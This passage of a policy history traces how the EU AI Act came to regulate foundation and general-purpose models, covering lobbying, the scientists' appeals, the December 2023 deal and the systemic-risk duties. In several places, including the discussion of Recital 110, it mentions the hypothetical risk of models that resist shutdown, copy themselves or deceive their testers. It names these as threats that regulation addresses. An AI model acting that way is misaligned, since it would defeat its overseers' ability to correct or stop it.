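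The European AI Forum did not oppose tiers in principle, but it wanted the stricter duties to depend on a model's openness. A developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have had no further obligations. The Forum rejected compute as a criterion, saying it did not correlate with capability. That was an overstatement. Compute is only a rough guide to capability, but the most capable models of 2023 had also taken enormous amounts of it to train. The statement also confused training compute with operations per second, which measure a computer's speed.

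DigitalEurope supported the three governments most directly. It cited Commission data suggesting that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put one AI product on the market. This figure is a poor argument for the non-paper, because it concerns the cost of product rules, which the non-paper would have left in place.

The German AI Association sought a compromise because its members had conflicting interests. Some developed foundation models and feared having to reveal trade secrets. Many more built products on other companies' models and needed good documentation to meet their own duties and judge their liability. The association also pointed out that downstream companies might turn to the few developers rich enough to promise to cover their legal costs, which would strengthen the largest firms. It agreed with the governments that the Act should focus on uses, but accepted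 that developers should have some minimum binding obligations to their customers. The non-paper's supporters usually presented light rules as a help to small companies, but the association's concerns gave good reason to think such rules could also hurt them.

### The lobbying record

Much of the available evidence on lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023. Industry and trade associations had 84 of these, civil society 12, and academics or research institutes one.

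The group also obtained company papers through freedom-of-information requests to the Swedish government. Microsoft wanted to delete Parliament's references to independent experts and to exempt foundation models that a company had not placed on the market. This exemption would have covered models used only inside the company that developed them, which matters to people worried about loss of control. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles.

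The American companies disagreed. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft supported rules for only the most capable models. A few days later Google asked the negotiators to reject the special tier for those models, comparing it to regulating how a car is built instead of crash-testing it. The press first reported the tiers on 17 October, four days after the date on Microsoft's paper, so Corporate Europe Observatory infers that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. This is likely, although the paper does not show who supplied the information.

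In Germany, Aleph Alpha listed the AI Act as a lobbying subject in the register of the Bundestag (2023), the German parliament, in August 2023. Between June and November, the company had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate applications and not models. This is hard to reconcile with the statement it had signed in October, which proposed outside testing and audits for closed models.

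Mistral's main political connection was O, who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. O became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). While in office, O had called for more regulation of AI, even if that made Europe's rules different from America's. France's ethics authority barred O from lobbying former government colleagues, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which does not document any breach. Mistral opened a Brussels office in the summer of 2023 and put O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. The company denied lobbying to block regulation.

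Both start-ups had unusually good access to their governments, and their arguments closely resembled the governments' position, but this does not establish that the start-ups caused that position. Microsoft and several trade associations also argued for regulating uses, which was the principle of the Commission's original proposal, and France and Germany had their own reasons to want a domestic AI industry. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French start-up, Dust, boasted after a dinner with President Macron that his suggestion had led to an announcement the following week, but he did not link it to the Act.

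There is less evidence for the suspicion that Mistral was acting for Microsoft. In February 2024 the two companies announced a partnership that included a €15 million investment by Microsoft, and Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) found that the companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied to soften the law. The overlap justifies the MEPs' question but does not prove coordination, and Microsoft had accepted rules in its October paper for the most capable models, while Mistral opposed those rules.

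### The failed meeting of 27 November

The Commission tried to rescue the talks on 19 November with a compromise text, which Taylor Wessing describes as a weaker version of the tiered approach. The text replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and required a model card for each one. It added monitoring duties for models with systemic risk, which the Commission would at first identify by their compute, and provided for non-binding codes of practice. It did not mention sanctions. Negotiators discussed the text on 21 November without reaching agreement.

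The co-legislators met again on 27 November. Parliament's negotiators would now accept a code of conduct if the law also contained some basic duties, such as giving downstream companies the technical information they needed to comply. For models with systemic risk, Parliament still wanted binding rules on evaluation, testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament also suggested that the future AI Office could examine these models and their documentation, that the criteria for selecting them could change with the technology, and that models used in basic research could be exempt.

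The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, and the meeting ended without progress. But the next day, the presidency sent the other governments its draft articles with binding duties for the most capable models. It therefore probably refused because it lacked a mandate from the Council, and Spain was already asking for a new one.

National ambassadors were due to discuss that mandate on 1 December, five days before the final trilogue. Table.Media reported that France still opposed strict rules in the ambassadors' talks before the trilogue and wanted "regulated self-regulation", while other governments were somewhat more flexible, even though Germany and Italy had backed the French position in the non-paper.

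## The scientists' letters and their arguments, November 2023

Bengio and Marcus had already objected to weaker rules for foundation models when TIME published *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* in November 2023. In the last days of that month, other scientists, ethicists and campaign groups joined them in four public appeals. All four opposed self-regulation and called for binding rules that would cover the developers of these models.

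### Who signed the appeals

The AI4People Institute, a Brussels AI ethics group, wrote to President Macron, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and Chancellor Scholz on 26 November. The lead signatories of its letter, *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), were the philosopher Luciano Floridi, founding director of Yale University's Digital Ethics Center, and Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, the institute's president. Sixteen others co-signed, most of them academics, most commonly in law. One co-signatory, Patrice Chazerand, was a former public affairs director at DigitalEurope, which had published its joint statement against the tiers three days earlier.

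The next day, Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) and 11 other AI specialists addressed French readers in Le Monde with *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position*. Raja Chatila is an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sorbonne University and had also signed the AI4People letter. Nicolas Miailhe founded The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy.

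Two more letters came out at about the same time. One supported Spain's tiered approach and had its own website, which explained the scheme and answered common questions. *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks* (2023) describes the letter's signatories as researchers, think tanks and civil society organisations. They included a Washington group that campaigns against monopolies, according to Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*. The other letter warned that people would see a weakened or failed Act as a "historic failure". It went to the German government on 28 November, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

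In *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*, Marcus wrote that "a bunch of us" had signed these two letters, and named Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Marietje Schaake and himself. He probably meant that all five signed both, but he does not list each letter's signatories separately. The Innovator also reported that Bengio, Hinton and Marcus had signed both, but it drew on Marcus's post, so its report adds little independent confirmation.

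| Appeal | Date | Addressed to | Known signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4People letter | 26 November | The leaders of France, Italy and Germany | Floridi, Baracchi Bonvicini and 16 others, including Chatila |
| Le Monde op-ed | 27 November | French readers | 14 specialists, including Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe |
| Letter supporting the tiered approach | A few days before 28 November | Policymakers and the public | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Schaake, Marcus and the Open Markets Institute |
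| Letter to the German government | 28 November | The German government | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Schaake and Marcus |

AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), a statement that accompanied its letter, went further, claiming that most voices in the scientific community thought the three governments were representing non-European interests. The appeals cannot establish such a majority, because they carry a few dozen known names, and LeCun and other researchers had taken the opposite side.

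Some of the signatories also argued their case individually. In a video that month, Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford University, called the French and German resistance a mistake. She wanted the strictest scrutiny for the most powerful companies, as in many other industries. Daniel Privitera, who headed the Center for AI Risks and Impacts (KIRA), told Table.Media on 24 November that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models and that Europe would suffer if it let American developers write their own rules.

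Bengio's sharpest comment was that an exemption "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public" and even against the spirit of the Act. The remark was his own and is not in the Le Monde op-ed. It appears in a 1 December proposal from Stanford CRFM, the university's research centre for foundation models. Schaake was one of the proposal's five co-authors.

### What only the developer can know or repair

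In the letter to the German government, the signatories argued that only a model's developers have access to its training data, the design of its safeguards and its likely weak points, so if developers do not deal with severe risks, nobody else will.

The best reply is that developers can share what they know. The three governments' model card would have given customers some of this information, and customers can require more by contract. With an open model, outsiders can look for faults themselves. Developers' knowledge is therefore a good reason to require disclosure, but it does not by itself show that the law should also require them to reduce the risks.

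But disclosure has limits. Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* pointed out that model cards rest on developers' own assessments, with no outside check. Google researchers had introduced the cards in 2019 and many companies already published them, so requiring them would have changed little. Developers also cannot disclose faults they have not found, and Bengio and colleagues wrote in Le Monde that even the designers of foundation models do not understand exactly how the models work. This weakens the German letter's claim about developers' knowledge, but it strengthens the case for compulsory testing. Bengio and colleagues wanted independent experts to test models before release and regularly afterwards.

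The letter supporting the tiered approach added that companies adapting a model lack both the access and the technical means to fix its underlying flaws. Schaake compared such flaws to an earthquake that ripples through many applications. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future* compared regulating only the applications to inspecting a building's rooms while ignoring its design.

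But a company can often make a product safe without repairing the model inside it. It can filter the output, restrict the product to a few tasks, have a person approve important decisions, or switch to another model. Supporters of model-level rules largely accepted this. The tiered-approach letter asked for only "some responsibility" to fall on developers, and the Future of Life Institute agreed that downstream companies would still have to manage the risks of their own products. Supporters and opponents disagreed about whether those companies could do enough, which depends largely on whether they can find the model's flaws.

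### A small company with a flawed model

Suppose a 12-person company in Brno sells insurers an assistant that answers policyholders' questions in Czech. The assistant uses a large developer's model through an API. The model was trained on very little Czech legal text, and in about one answer in 1,000 it misses an exclusion and wrongly tells a policyholder that their policy covers the damage.

Before launch, the company's staff check 500 answers. The chance that they see no such error is 0.999^500, or about 61%. They would have to check about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and each check requires someone who understands insurance. After launch, the assistant answers 20,000 questions a month, so about 20 customers a month get the wrong answer. Some of them go without cover they needed and complain to their insurer, which then turns to the company in Brno.

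Once it knows about the problem, the company could show the relevant clause of the policy next to every answer, or have a person check each answer about cover. These measures would prevent much of the harm, although the second might remove the reason for buying the assistant. The company might be able to fine-tune the model on Czech policies if the developer allows it, but the same 12 people would then have to test it again. They cannot change what the model learned in its original training.

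The developer could find the error much more cheaply, since it could run tens of thousands of tests once and share the results with every customer. Spain's tiered proposal would have required the developer to document its testing and give downstream companies information about the model. Under the non-paper, the developer might have mentioned weak performance in Czech in a model card, but it would at first have faced no penalty for leaving this out.

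Neither scheme would clearly have forced the developer to fix the model. Spain proposed requiring only the developers of the most capable models to reduce risks, and wrong answers about home insurance are unlikely to count as a systemic risk. For ordinary flaws like this one, the tiers would have done more to improve the information small companies received than the models they used. The argument that flaws cannot be repaired downstream is therefore strongest for dangerous abilities that a small company would never think to test for.

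### Why voluntary promises were not enough

The letter to the German government argued that voluntary rules work only if every developer follows them, because one unsafe model could endanger the public. It therefore called any agreement on self-regulation "vulnerable" and concluded that the law must ensure safety.

To illustrate this argument with invented numbers, suppose that 20 developers each have a 95% chance of keeping a safety promise, independently of one another. The chance that all of them keep it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In practice their choices would not be independent, because a company that sees a rival cut corners has a reason to do the same. AI4People made the related point that codes of conduct reward companies that take the risk of spending little on safety, which puts the others at a disadvantage.

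As evidence that companies could abandon a voluntary code, the Future of Life Institute cited X, formerly Twitter, which had recently left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation without the Commission being able to stop it. The Centre for Future Generations pointed to OpenAI, where the board had just dismissed leading figures and then rehired them. A company can make promises sincerely and still drop them when its leadership changes. Both cases show that voluntary arrangements are fragile, although neither involved a developer breaking a promise about the safety of a foundation model.

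Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) called the idea of "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron. This is a little unfair, because the non-paper would have made model cards compulsory and left open the possibility of sanctions later. Open Future argued more convincingly that waiting for repeated violations before designing sanctions would risk the same delay as with social media, where the EU had legislated only after the large platforms were dominant.

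The main weakness of the German letter's argument is that the law cannot guarantee safety either. Even if legal duties raised each developer's chance of complying from 95% to 99%, the chance that all 20 would comply would be only about 82%. A developer could also follow every rule and miss a danger, or build a model outside Europe and never sell it there. Binding rules can make an unsafe model less likely. That was enough to justify them over a code without penalties, but it is less than the letter promised.

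Another advantage of voluntary promises is that companies can act on them at once, whereas the Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. This is a good reason to ask for promises in the meantime, as Bengio and Hinton had done in October, but it is not an argument against legislation.

The governments' public replies were mostly about innovation and timing. A German spokesperson told TIME that regulating foundation models "too much too early" would hold back innovation, and a French spokesperson said France had always defended proportionate regulation. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, had said earlier in November that innovation should come before regulation. These replies don't address the possibility that a single unsafe model could do serious harm. They are more persuasive if that danger is still distant, and the letters did little to show that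 it isn't.

### Fewer than 20 companies

The letter supporting the tiered approach argued that the rules would be narrow. Because training a high-impact model costs so much, its signatories expected the rules to cover fewer than 20 developers worldwide, each capitalised at more than $100 million, compared with thousands of European companies that might use their models.

This answered a serious objection to Parliament's Article 28b. Economists at the think tank Bruegel had warned that applying every duty to every developer would strengthen companies that were already well ahead, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* therefore proposed a more graduated approach. According to Stanford CRFM, Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, also supported tiers because they would let new competitors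 grow without onerous restrictions.

Tiered rules also won support from some open-source advocates. Open Future thought independent open-source developers could not fulfil the duties in Article 28b. In July it had joined LAION, the code-sharing company GitHub and others in proposing basic duties for all foundation models and further duties for models that well-resourced organisations deployed at scale. It now defended Spain's similar scheme against the three governments.

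But the figure of 20 depended on a threshold that negotiators had not yet settled. It also covered only the heavier duties, since Spain wanted every foundation model developer to meet some basic requirements. The mention of $100 million was awkward for anyone trying to reassure the French and German governments, because Mistral and Aleph Alpha had both raised more than that and might have appeared to fall within the group. The signatories were describing the companies, not proposing $100 million as a criterion, but they could not promise that Europe's best-known developers would escape the heavier duties.

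Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, thought that very large companies could comply with the Act but worried that smaller ones might struggle, and named Aleph Alpha as an example. "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much," he said, as TIME reported.

Rishi Bommasani, Schaake and their three co-authors addressed the argument about cost in a proposal from Stanford CRFM. They listed 14 items that every commercial developer would have to publish, including its data sources, the computing power it used, the model's limitations and the results of its evaluations. They judged the technical cost to be minimal for 11 items and "some cost" for the other three, which covered data sources, a summary of the data, and risks and the steps taken against them. Most developers already had the information for their own purposes.

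These were informal judgements, and the Stanford group left out the cost of lawyers, which could be significant when a company has to reveal its data sources. The group also could not estimate the cost of the higher tier, which included internal and external testing, incident reporting and security for the model's weights (its trained parameters). It expected that cost to be small compared with the cost of building such a model. The estimates are good evidence that basic transparency is affordable, but much weaker evidence about the duties that worried Habeck.

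Selecting the models for the higher tier was harder. Google (2023) had argued in October that any threshold based on size, number of users, compute or data would fail to identify risk and would create loopholes. According to Marcus, Bengio replied that the criterion was imperfect and should be refined over time, but was much better than leaving foundation models out. Bommasani, Schaake and their co-authors wanted the AI Office to base the threshold on a model's demonstrated effect on society, measured, for example, by the number of paying customers, users of downstream products or queries.

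Their approach, a threshold based on demonstrated impact, suits harms that grow with use, such as biased answers in thousands of products. It would do little about a new model that is dangerous as soon as it is released, because the model has no customers before then. It also could not provide the scrutiny during development that Bengio, Hinton and Russell had asked for in October.

### Who would carry the liability

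The three governments said the exemption would protect European companies. The scientists replied that far more European companies would use foundation models than develop them, and that without rules for developers, the companies using the models would become what the tiered-approach letter called "liability magnets".

The Le Monde op-ed applied this point to France. It said that French and European success in aircraft, cars, construction, health and energy rested on controlling a product's critical functions and making them dependable. It added that a manufacturer that built an unreliable model into such a product could end up bearing sole responsibility for it, while the model's supplier bore none. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, also wanted rules for foundation models.

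Supporters of the rules often cited the alliance's 45,000 members. The Centre for Future Generations wrote that more than 45,000 small digital businesses supported including foundation models in the Act. That figure measures the alliance's size, not how many of its members had a view. But the alliance's support does show that European business was divided, and that the companies with most to lose from poor models did not all side with the governments.

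Mensch answered that companies selling regulated products would choose developers who offered good guarantees. This could work for an aircraft manufacturer, which buys a lot and employs many lawyers, but it is less plausible for the company in Brno, which would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. The Stanford group also argued that developers often have much more bargaining power than the companies building on their models.

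Yet rules for developers would not have removed the small company's liability, because the Act sets duties and fines but does not itself decide who must compensate an injured customer. The company in Brno would still be liable to the insurer under their contract, although better documentation might have helped it avoid the error or show that the fault lay elsewhere. The tiered-approach letter called regulation a "safety shield" for European industry, which is true of some risks and costs but not of liability in general. The October paper had addressed that problem more directly by asking governments to make developers legally liable, as BusinessLIVE's *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries* (2023) reported.

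Verfassungsblog also overstated the non-paper's effect when it wrote that the proposal shifted all compliance and liability costs to downstream users. Those costs would have shifted only for models that developers sold to other companies, where small companies were most exposed.

The op-ed added that complying with the Act would serve as a mark of trust for new European developers and give them an advantage abroad. It offered no evidence that customers would pay for such a mark, although the three governments' own worry about trust in smaller developers suggested that some might.

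### Public safety and loss of control

By November 2023, Bengio, Hinton and Russell were closely associated with warnings about AI that humans could not control, but neither the AI4People letter nor the Le Monde op-ed mentions loss of control. The long passages that Marcus quotes from the other two letters don't mention it either.

The signatories described a wide range of other dangers. AI4People listed privacy violations, bias, discrimination and threats to national security. The op-ed warned of a "tsunami" of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents, and said the effects might threaten democracy. The German letter warned of severe risks to the safety of millions of people but did not say what would cause them. The tiered-approach letter said the risk was not yet fully understood and was systemic, mainly because one flawed model could cause thousands of applications to fail.

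The op-ed comes closest to the October paper where it says that foundation models can carry out "undesired actions". This phrase would cover both a model that resists being shut down and an assistant that sends an email to the wrong person. The op-ed connects such actions with disinformation, fraud and cyber accidents, and does not discuss models that pursue goals of their own.

Other campaigners were more explicit that month. The Centre for Future Generations wrote that foundation models could soon pose a serious risk of misuse "and perhaps even loss of control", and urged political leaders to prepare for systems that outsmart humans. The Future of Life Institute said that no other product can autonomously deceive its users. The idea was therefore familiar in the debate, but the best-known scientists did not rely on it in their joint appeals.

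By writing more broadly about public safety and shared responsibility, Bengio, Hinton and Russell could make a common case with people who disagreed with them about the future of AI. Marcus doubted that "runaway AI" was a real problem, and mentioned it only as one more thing that would go uncovered if the Act failed. Schaake complained in her Stanford proposal that the debate too often turned into speculation about "phantom societal risks and phantom compliance costs". Neither would have been likely to sign a letter based on the possibility of human extinction.

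This case was also more persuasive to the governments the scientists were addressing. Officials in Berlin could accept that a small company should not have to pay for a developer's mistakes without accepting any forecast about superhuman machines. The Act already addressed safety and fundamental rights, so negotiators would not have needed a new legal basis for those concerns. The argument for basic duties would still hold if loss of control proved impossible.

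The drawback was that the appeals gave lawmakers little guidance on loss of control. A developer could respond to them by testing for bias, false statements and weak security without checking whether its model would try to copy itself or avoid being shut down. The op-ed and the AI4People letter include none of the October paper's requests for self-replication tests, licences and a power to pause development, and the tiered-approach letter supported a Spanish scheme that had neither licences nor a power to pause.

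Several of the main arguments also depended on a developer supplying its model to others. If a company uses its own model only internally, there are no downstream users who might be unable to repair it and no small businesses liable for it, but the model could still escape control. The German letter's argument about a single unsafe model covers that case, and the op-ed said developers should take responsibility from the design stage, but neither explained what a developer should do about models it had not released.

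Google had argued in its October paper that lawmakers could not write appropriate and proportionate requirements without a clear definition of the risk. Google was trying to stop the special tier, and uncertainty about a danger is a poor reason to do nothing about it. But Google was right that a law must specify which dangers developers should look for, and words such as "systemic" and "public safety" are too vague for that. AI4People was vaguer still, since it asked the EU to approve the Act "in its original form". The Commission's original proposal had no rules for foundation models, so the signatories presumably meant the text before the three governments intervened.

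### The ControlAI poll

ControlAI, a group campaigning against the exemption, commissioned a YouGov poll that came out on 29 November. Davies's *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* reports that YouGov surveyed 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. More than two-thirds supported regulating foundation models. More than 80% wanted the companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damages, instead of passing the blame to users and to the small and medium-sized businesses that distribute or deploy the models.

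Davies reports the results without the exact questions. Their wording matters a great deal because few people in 2023 had a settled opinion about foundation models, and many would have relied on the explanation in the question. If the liability question described companies as "shifting the blame" to small businesses, as Davies's account does, it would have encouraged people to agree. That question was also about paying for damage, whereas the negotiators were arguing over testing, documentation and other duties.

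The poll's sample was large enough that chance alone would not explain a majority above two-thirds, since a random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If YouGov divided the sample equally, each country had only 250 respondents and a margin of about six points. The poll covered only four large countries, so it is weak evidence for Davies's description of the result as the view of "European citizens". It suggests that the three governments could not count on public enthusiasm for an exemption, but it cannot show how strongly people felt or whether they would have accepted higher costs for European developers.

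ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* later listed the defeat of the exemption among the group's achievements. The campaign may have added to the public pressure, as the scientists' letters may have, but a large effect is hard to establish because Spain had sent out its draft articles with binding duties the day before the poll appeared.

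## The December 2023 agreement and the systemic-risk rules

The member states' ambassadors gave the Spanish presidency its new mandate at meetings on 29 November and 1 December. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a January note on the final text, gives the mandate's compute threshold for systemic risk as 10^26 FLOP. Spain had used the same figure in its draft articles of 28 November. The ambassadors had therefore probably accepted the draft's main idea of binding duties for the most capable models, although France was still arguing for "regulated self-regulation". If so, the exemption already had little chance of being adopted when the final trilogue began on 6 December.

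### Three days of talks

Negotiators started with general-purpose models. By early Thursday, 7 December, they had provisionally agreed that the Commission would keep a list of models with systemic risk and that all providers would publish summaries of their training content, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. The session ran for more than 22 hours before a dispute over police use of AI forced a break. Talks resumed on Friday and ended late that night. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, put the total negotiating time at 37 hours in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023).

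The question that had nearly ended the talks in November was thus among the first that negotiators settled in December, while facial recognition took longer. All sides were also short of time. There was no room for another trilogue before the end of the year, as the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* pointed out, and Parliament faced elections in June 2024.

The deal was political, and much of the wording did not exist yet. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv, told Hendrix (2023), in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, that some articles still had no agreed text. Comparing the Spanish draft with the Act as adopted gives a fair idea of what changed in the last stage:

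| Issue | Spanish draft, 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the model | Required for every general-purpose model | Required only for models with systemic risk, with adversarial testing added |
| Systemic risks to assess | Those from selling, deploying or using the model | Those from developing, selling or using it |
| Compute presumption | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Energy use | A possible topic for codes of practice | Part of the technical documentation |
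| Open-source models without systemic risk | Possible exemption from the whole Act | Exemption from some documentation duties |

The European Parliament gained adversarial testing, energy-use reporting and a lower threshold in the deal. When it announced the agreement, it credited its negotiators with securing six stricter duties for models with systemic risk. This gave them too much credit, because three of the duties (assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and ensuring cybersecurity) were already in the Spanish draft.

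In return, Parliament dropped nearly all the duties that its Article 28b would have placed on developers of ordinary models, such as reducing risks and checking training data for bias. The negotiators even dropped Spain's proposal for a general duty to evaluate models. The governments also kept codes of practice as the main way to comply and won extra time for models already on the market.

### Resistance from Paris, and adoption

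President Macron said in Toulouse, three days after the agreement was reached, that the rules could hurt Europe's ability to compete, according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). He objected that Europe would regulate more than its competitors. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said on 27 December that the hurdles for large foundation models would disadvantage new and smaller companies, as Akin Gump's *Germany, France, and Italy to Agree on Common Position* reported.

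Belgium took over the Council presidency in January and presented the full text to the governments on the 24th. According to Bertuzzi (2024), France tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and to gather enough opposition to win concessions or even defeat the deal. The Belgians refused to reopen the text and asked the governments to accept or reject it as it stood.

France's plan depended on Germany. Without Germany, France and Italy had 28.48% of the EU's population on the 2023 figures, and would have needed at least two more states with over 6.5% between them to block the Act. Wissing's coalition partners did not support him, and the German government backed the text at the end of January. Italy did not want a fight either, because it had no leading AI start-up to defend and had just taken on the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major topic.

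The French government was divided over the deal. The economy ministry opposed it, but the culture ministry wanted its protections for copyright holders and the interior ministry liked its exceptions for the police. France eventually accepted the text "with strict conditions", and the ambassadors approved it unanimously on 2 February. The conditions concerned how the EU would apply the law. France wanted the EU to protect trade secrets and avoid administrative overload, according to Insurance Journal (2024), and to reconsider the criteria for systemic risk, according to Bertuzzi. The conditions did not change the articles, and an unnamed source told Agence Europe that the text had seen few last-minute changes (*AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*).

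Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May, without changing the duties for general-purpose models that negotiators had agreed in December.

### Duties for every provider

Article 53 sets out what the provider of any general-purpose model must do:

- Keep technical documentation on the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
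- Give downstream companies enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have refused to let others mine their work for data.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

These are mostly duties to document and share information. The company in Brno with the Czech insurance assistant could expect better information about its supplier's model, but Article 53 would not make the supplier fix the errors. The scientists had argued in November that downstream companies could neither see a model's flaws nor repair them. For ordinary models, lawmakers responded by requiring more disclosure but largely did not address repairs.

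Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies. To qualify for this exemption, a provider must release the model under a free licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, because a model's weights reveal little about the data used to train it.

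This partly met the requests that LAION and other open-source advocates had made in the spring. It also helped Mistral, which had released its first model under an open licence in September 2023.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a provider that publishes the weights of such a model has the same duties as one that keeps them secret. Lawmakers did not forbid the open release of these models, although one of the Act's recitals notes that compliance may be harder to ensure afterward. They also left unresolved how the cybersecurity duty should apply to weights that anyone can download, where it makes much less sense than for weights that a company is trying to protect from theft.

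### Systemic risk and the duties that follow from it

Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer to the companies that build on its model.

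The Spanish draft had defined the harm as a serious negative impact on "products, capital and services" and on society. It named national security, public policy and public health but did not mention fundamental rights. The final definition included them, which brought it closer to Parliament's view of the law's purpose.

A model with systemic risk brings four further duties under Article 55. Its provider must:

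- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- record serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

For people worried about loss of control, the most useful change from the Spanish draft is that providers must now assess systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. This at least lets the AI Office ask about the period before a model leaves the company training it, which had worried Bengio, Hinton and Russell in October. But the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a company that never sells its most dangerous model may have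 few obligations under it.

Article 55 also sets few specific standards. It requires providers to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity and "mitigate" risks, but it sets no level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. It also does not explicitly require providers to withhold a model whose risks they cannot reduce. One could read that duty into the word "mitigate", but a company under pressure from investors to release a finished model might not.

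Some legal scholars think the definition focuses on the wrong thing. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, see no good reason why large-scale discrimination, manipulation or false statements should count as systemic only when they come from the most advanced models. They draw on finance, where systemic risk usually means that one failure sets off others, as when the collapse of a few banks spreads to the rest. In that sense, a modest model built into hundreds of hiring systems could pose more systemic risk than a powerful one that few people use.

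This criticism is convincing for bias, and it is close to what the AI Now Institute and its co-authors had argued in April 2023. The criticism is less convincing for loss of control, because a model needs considerable ability to deceive its testers or copy itself to another company's servers. A law about that danger should therefore concentrate on the most capable models. The problem is that lawmakers used one definition for both kinds of risk.

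### Codes of practice

Articles 53 and 55 do not settle most of the practical questions, such as which tests to run and what to report. Article 56 leaves these to codes of practice, which the AI Office must encourage and facilitate. The codes must cover at least the duties in the two articles, including the types and sources of systemic risk and how to assess and manage them. The office may invite all providers to help draw up a code, and civil society groups, academics and independent experts may support the process. Scientists could therefore contribute to the drafting but had no right to decide what the codes would say.

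On the night of the deal, Fortune (2023) reported that developers of models with systemic risk would have to sign a "voluntary code of conduct". A provider can refuse to sign the code, but it must then show the Commission that it meets its duties in some other adequate way. The reported arrangement sounds very like the French, German and Italian non-paper, but the non-paper would have left providers with no duty to meet if they refused to sign.

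If a code is not ready in time or the AI Office finds it inadequate, the Commission can lay down common rules itself. This gave the companies a reason to negotiate seriously, since a weak code might lead to rules they had not helped to write. Parliament's negotiators also insisted that codes should serve only until the EU publishes harmonised technical standards.

The three governments could still claim a partial success. They had wanted codes of conduct in line with international principles, and the law left much of the practical detail to codes. But it also backed those codes with enforceable duties, which the governments had wanted to avoid.

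### Loss of control in Recital 110

Loss of control is mentioned in Recital 110 of the AI Act, which gives examples of systemic risk, but not in the Act's articles. The recital begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to public health and democratic processes, and illegal or false content. It then lists risks to which "international approaches" have drawn attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models "making copies of themselves" or training other models.

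The first phrase covers a model that behaves in ways its developers did not intend and cannot easily correct. Self-replication is a more specific danger, because switching off a model achieves little if copies are running elsewhere. A model that trains others could pass on its faults, or help produce more capable models faster than people can check them. The recital also names a model's autonomy and access to tools as factors that influence systemic risk, and states that these risks can arise at any point in the model's life.

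This closely resembles what Bengio, Hinton and Russell had described in October, but the wording is cautious. Lawmakers attributed the concern to others and did not say how serious they thought it was. They also left out the October argument's reasons why control might fail, such as a model behaving well only during tests or resisting being switched off.

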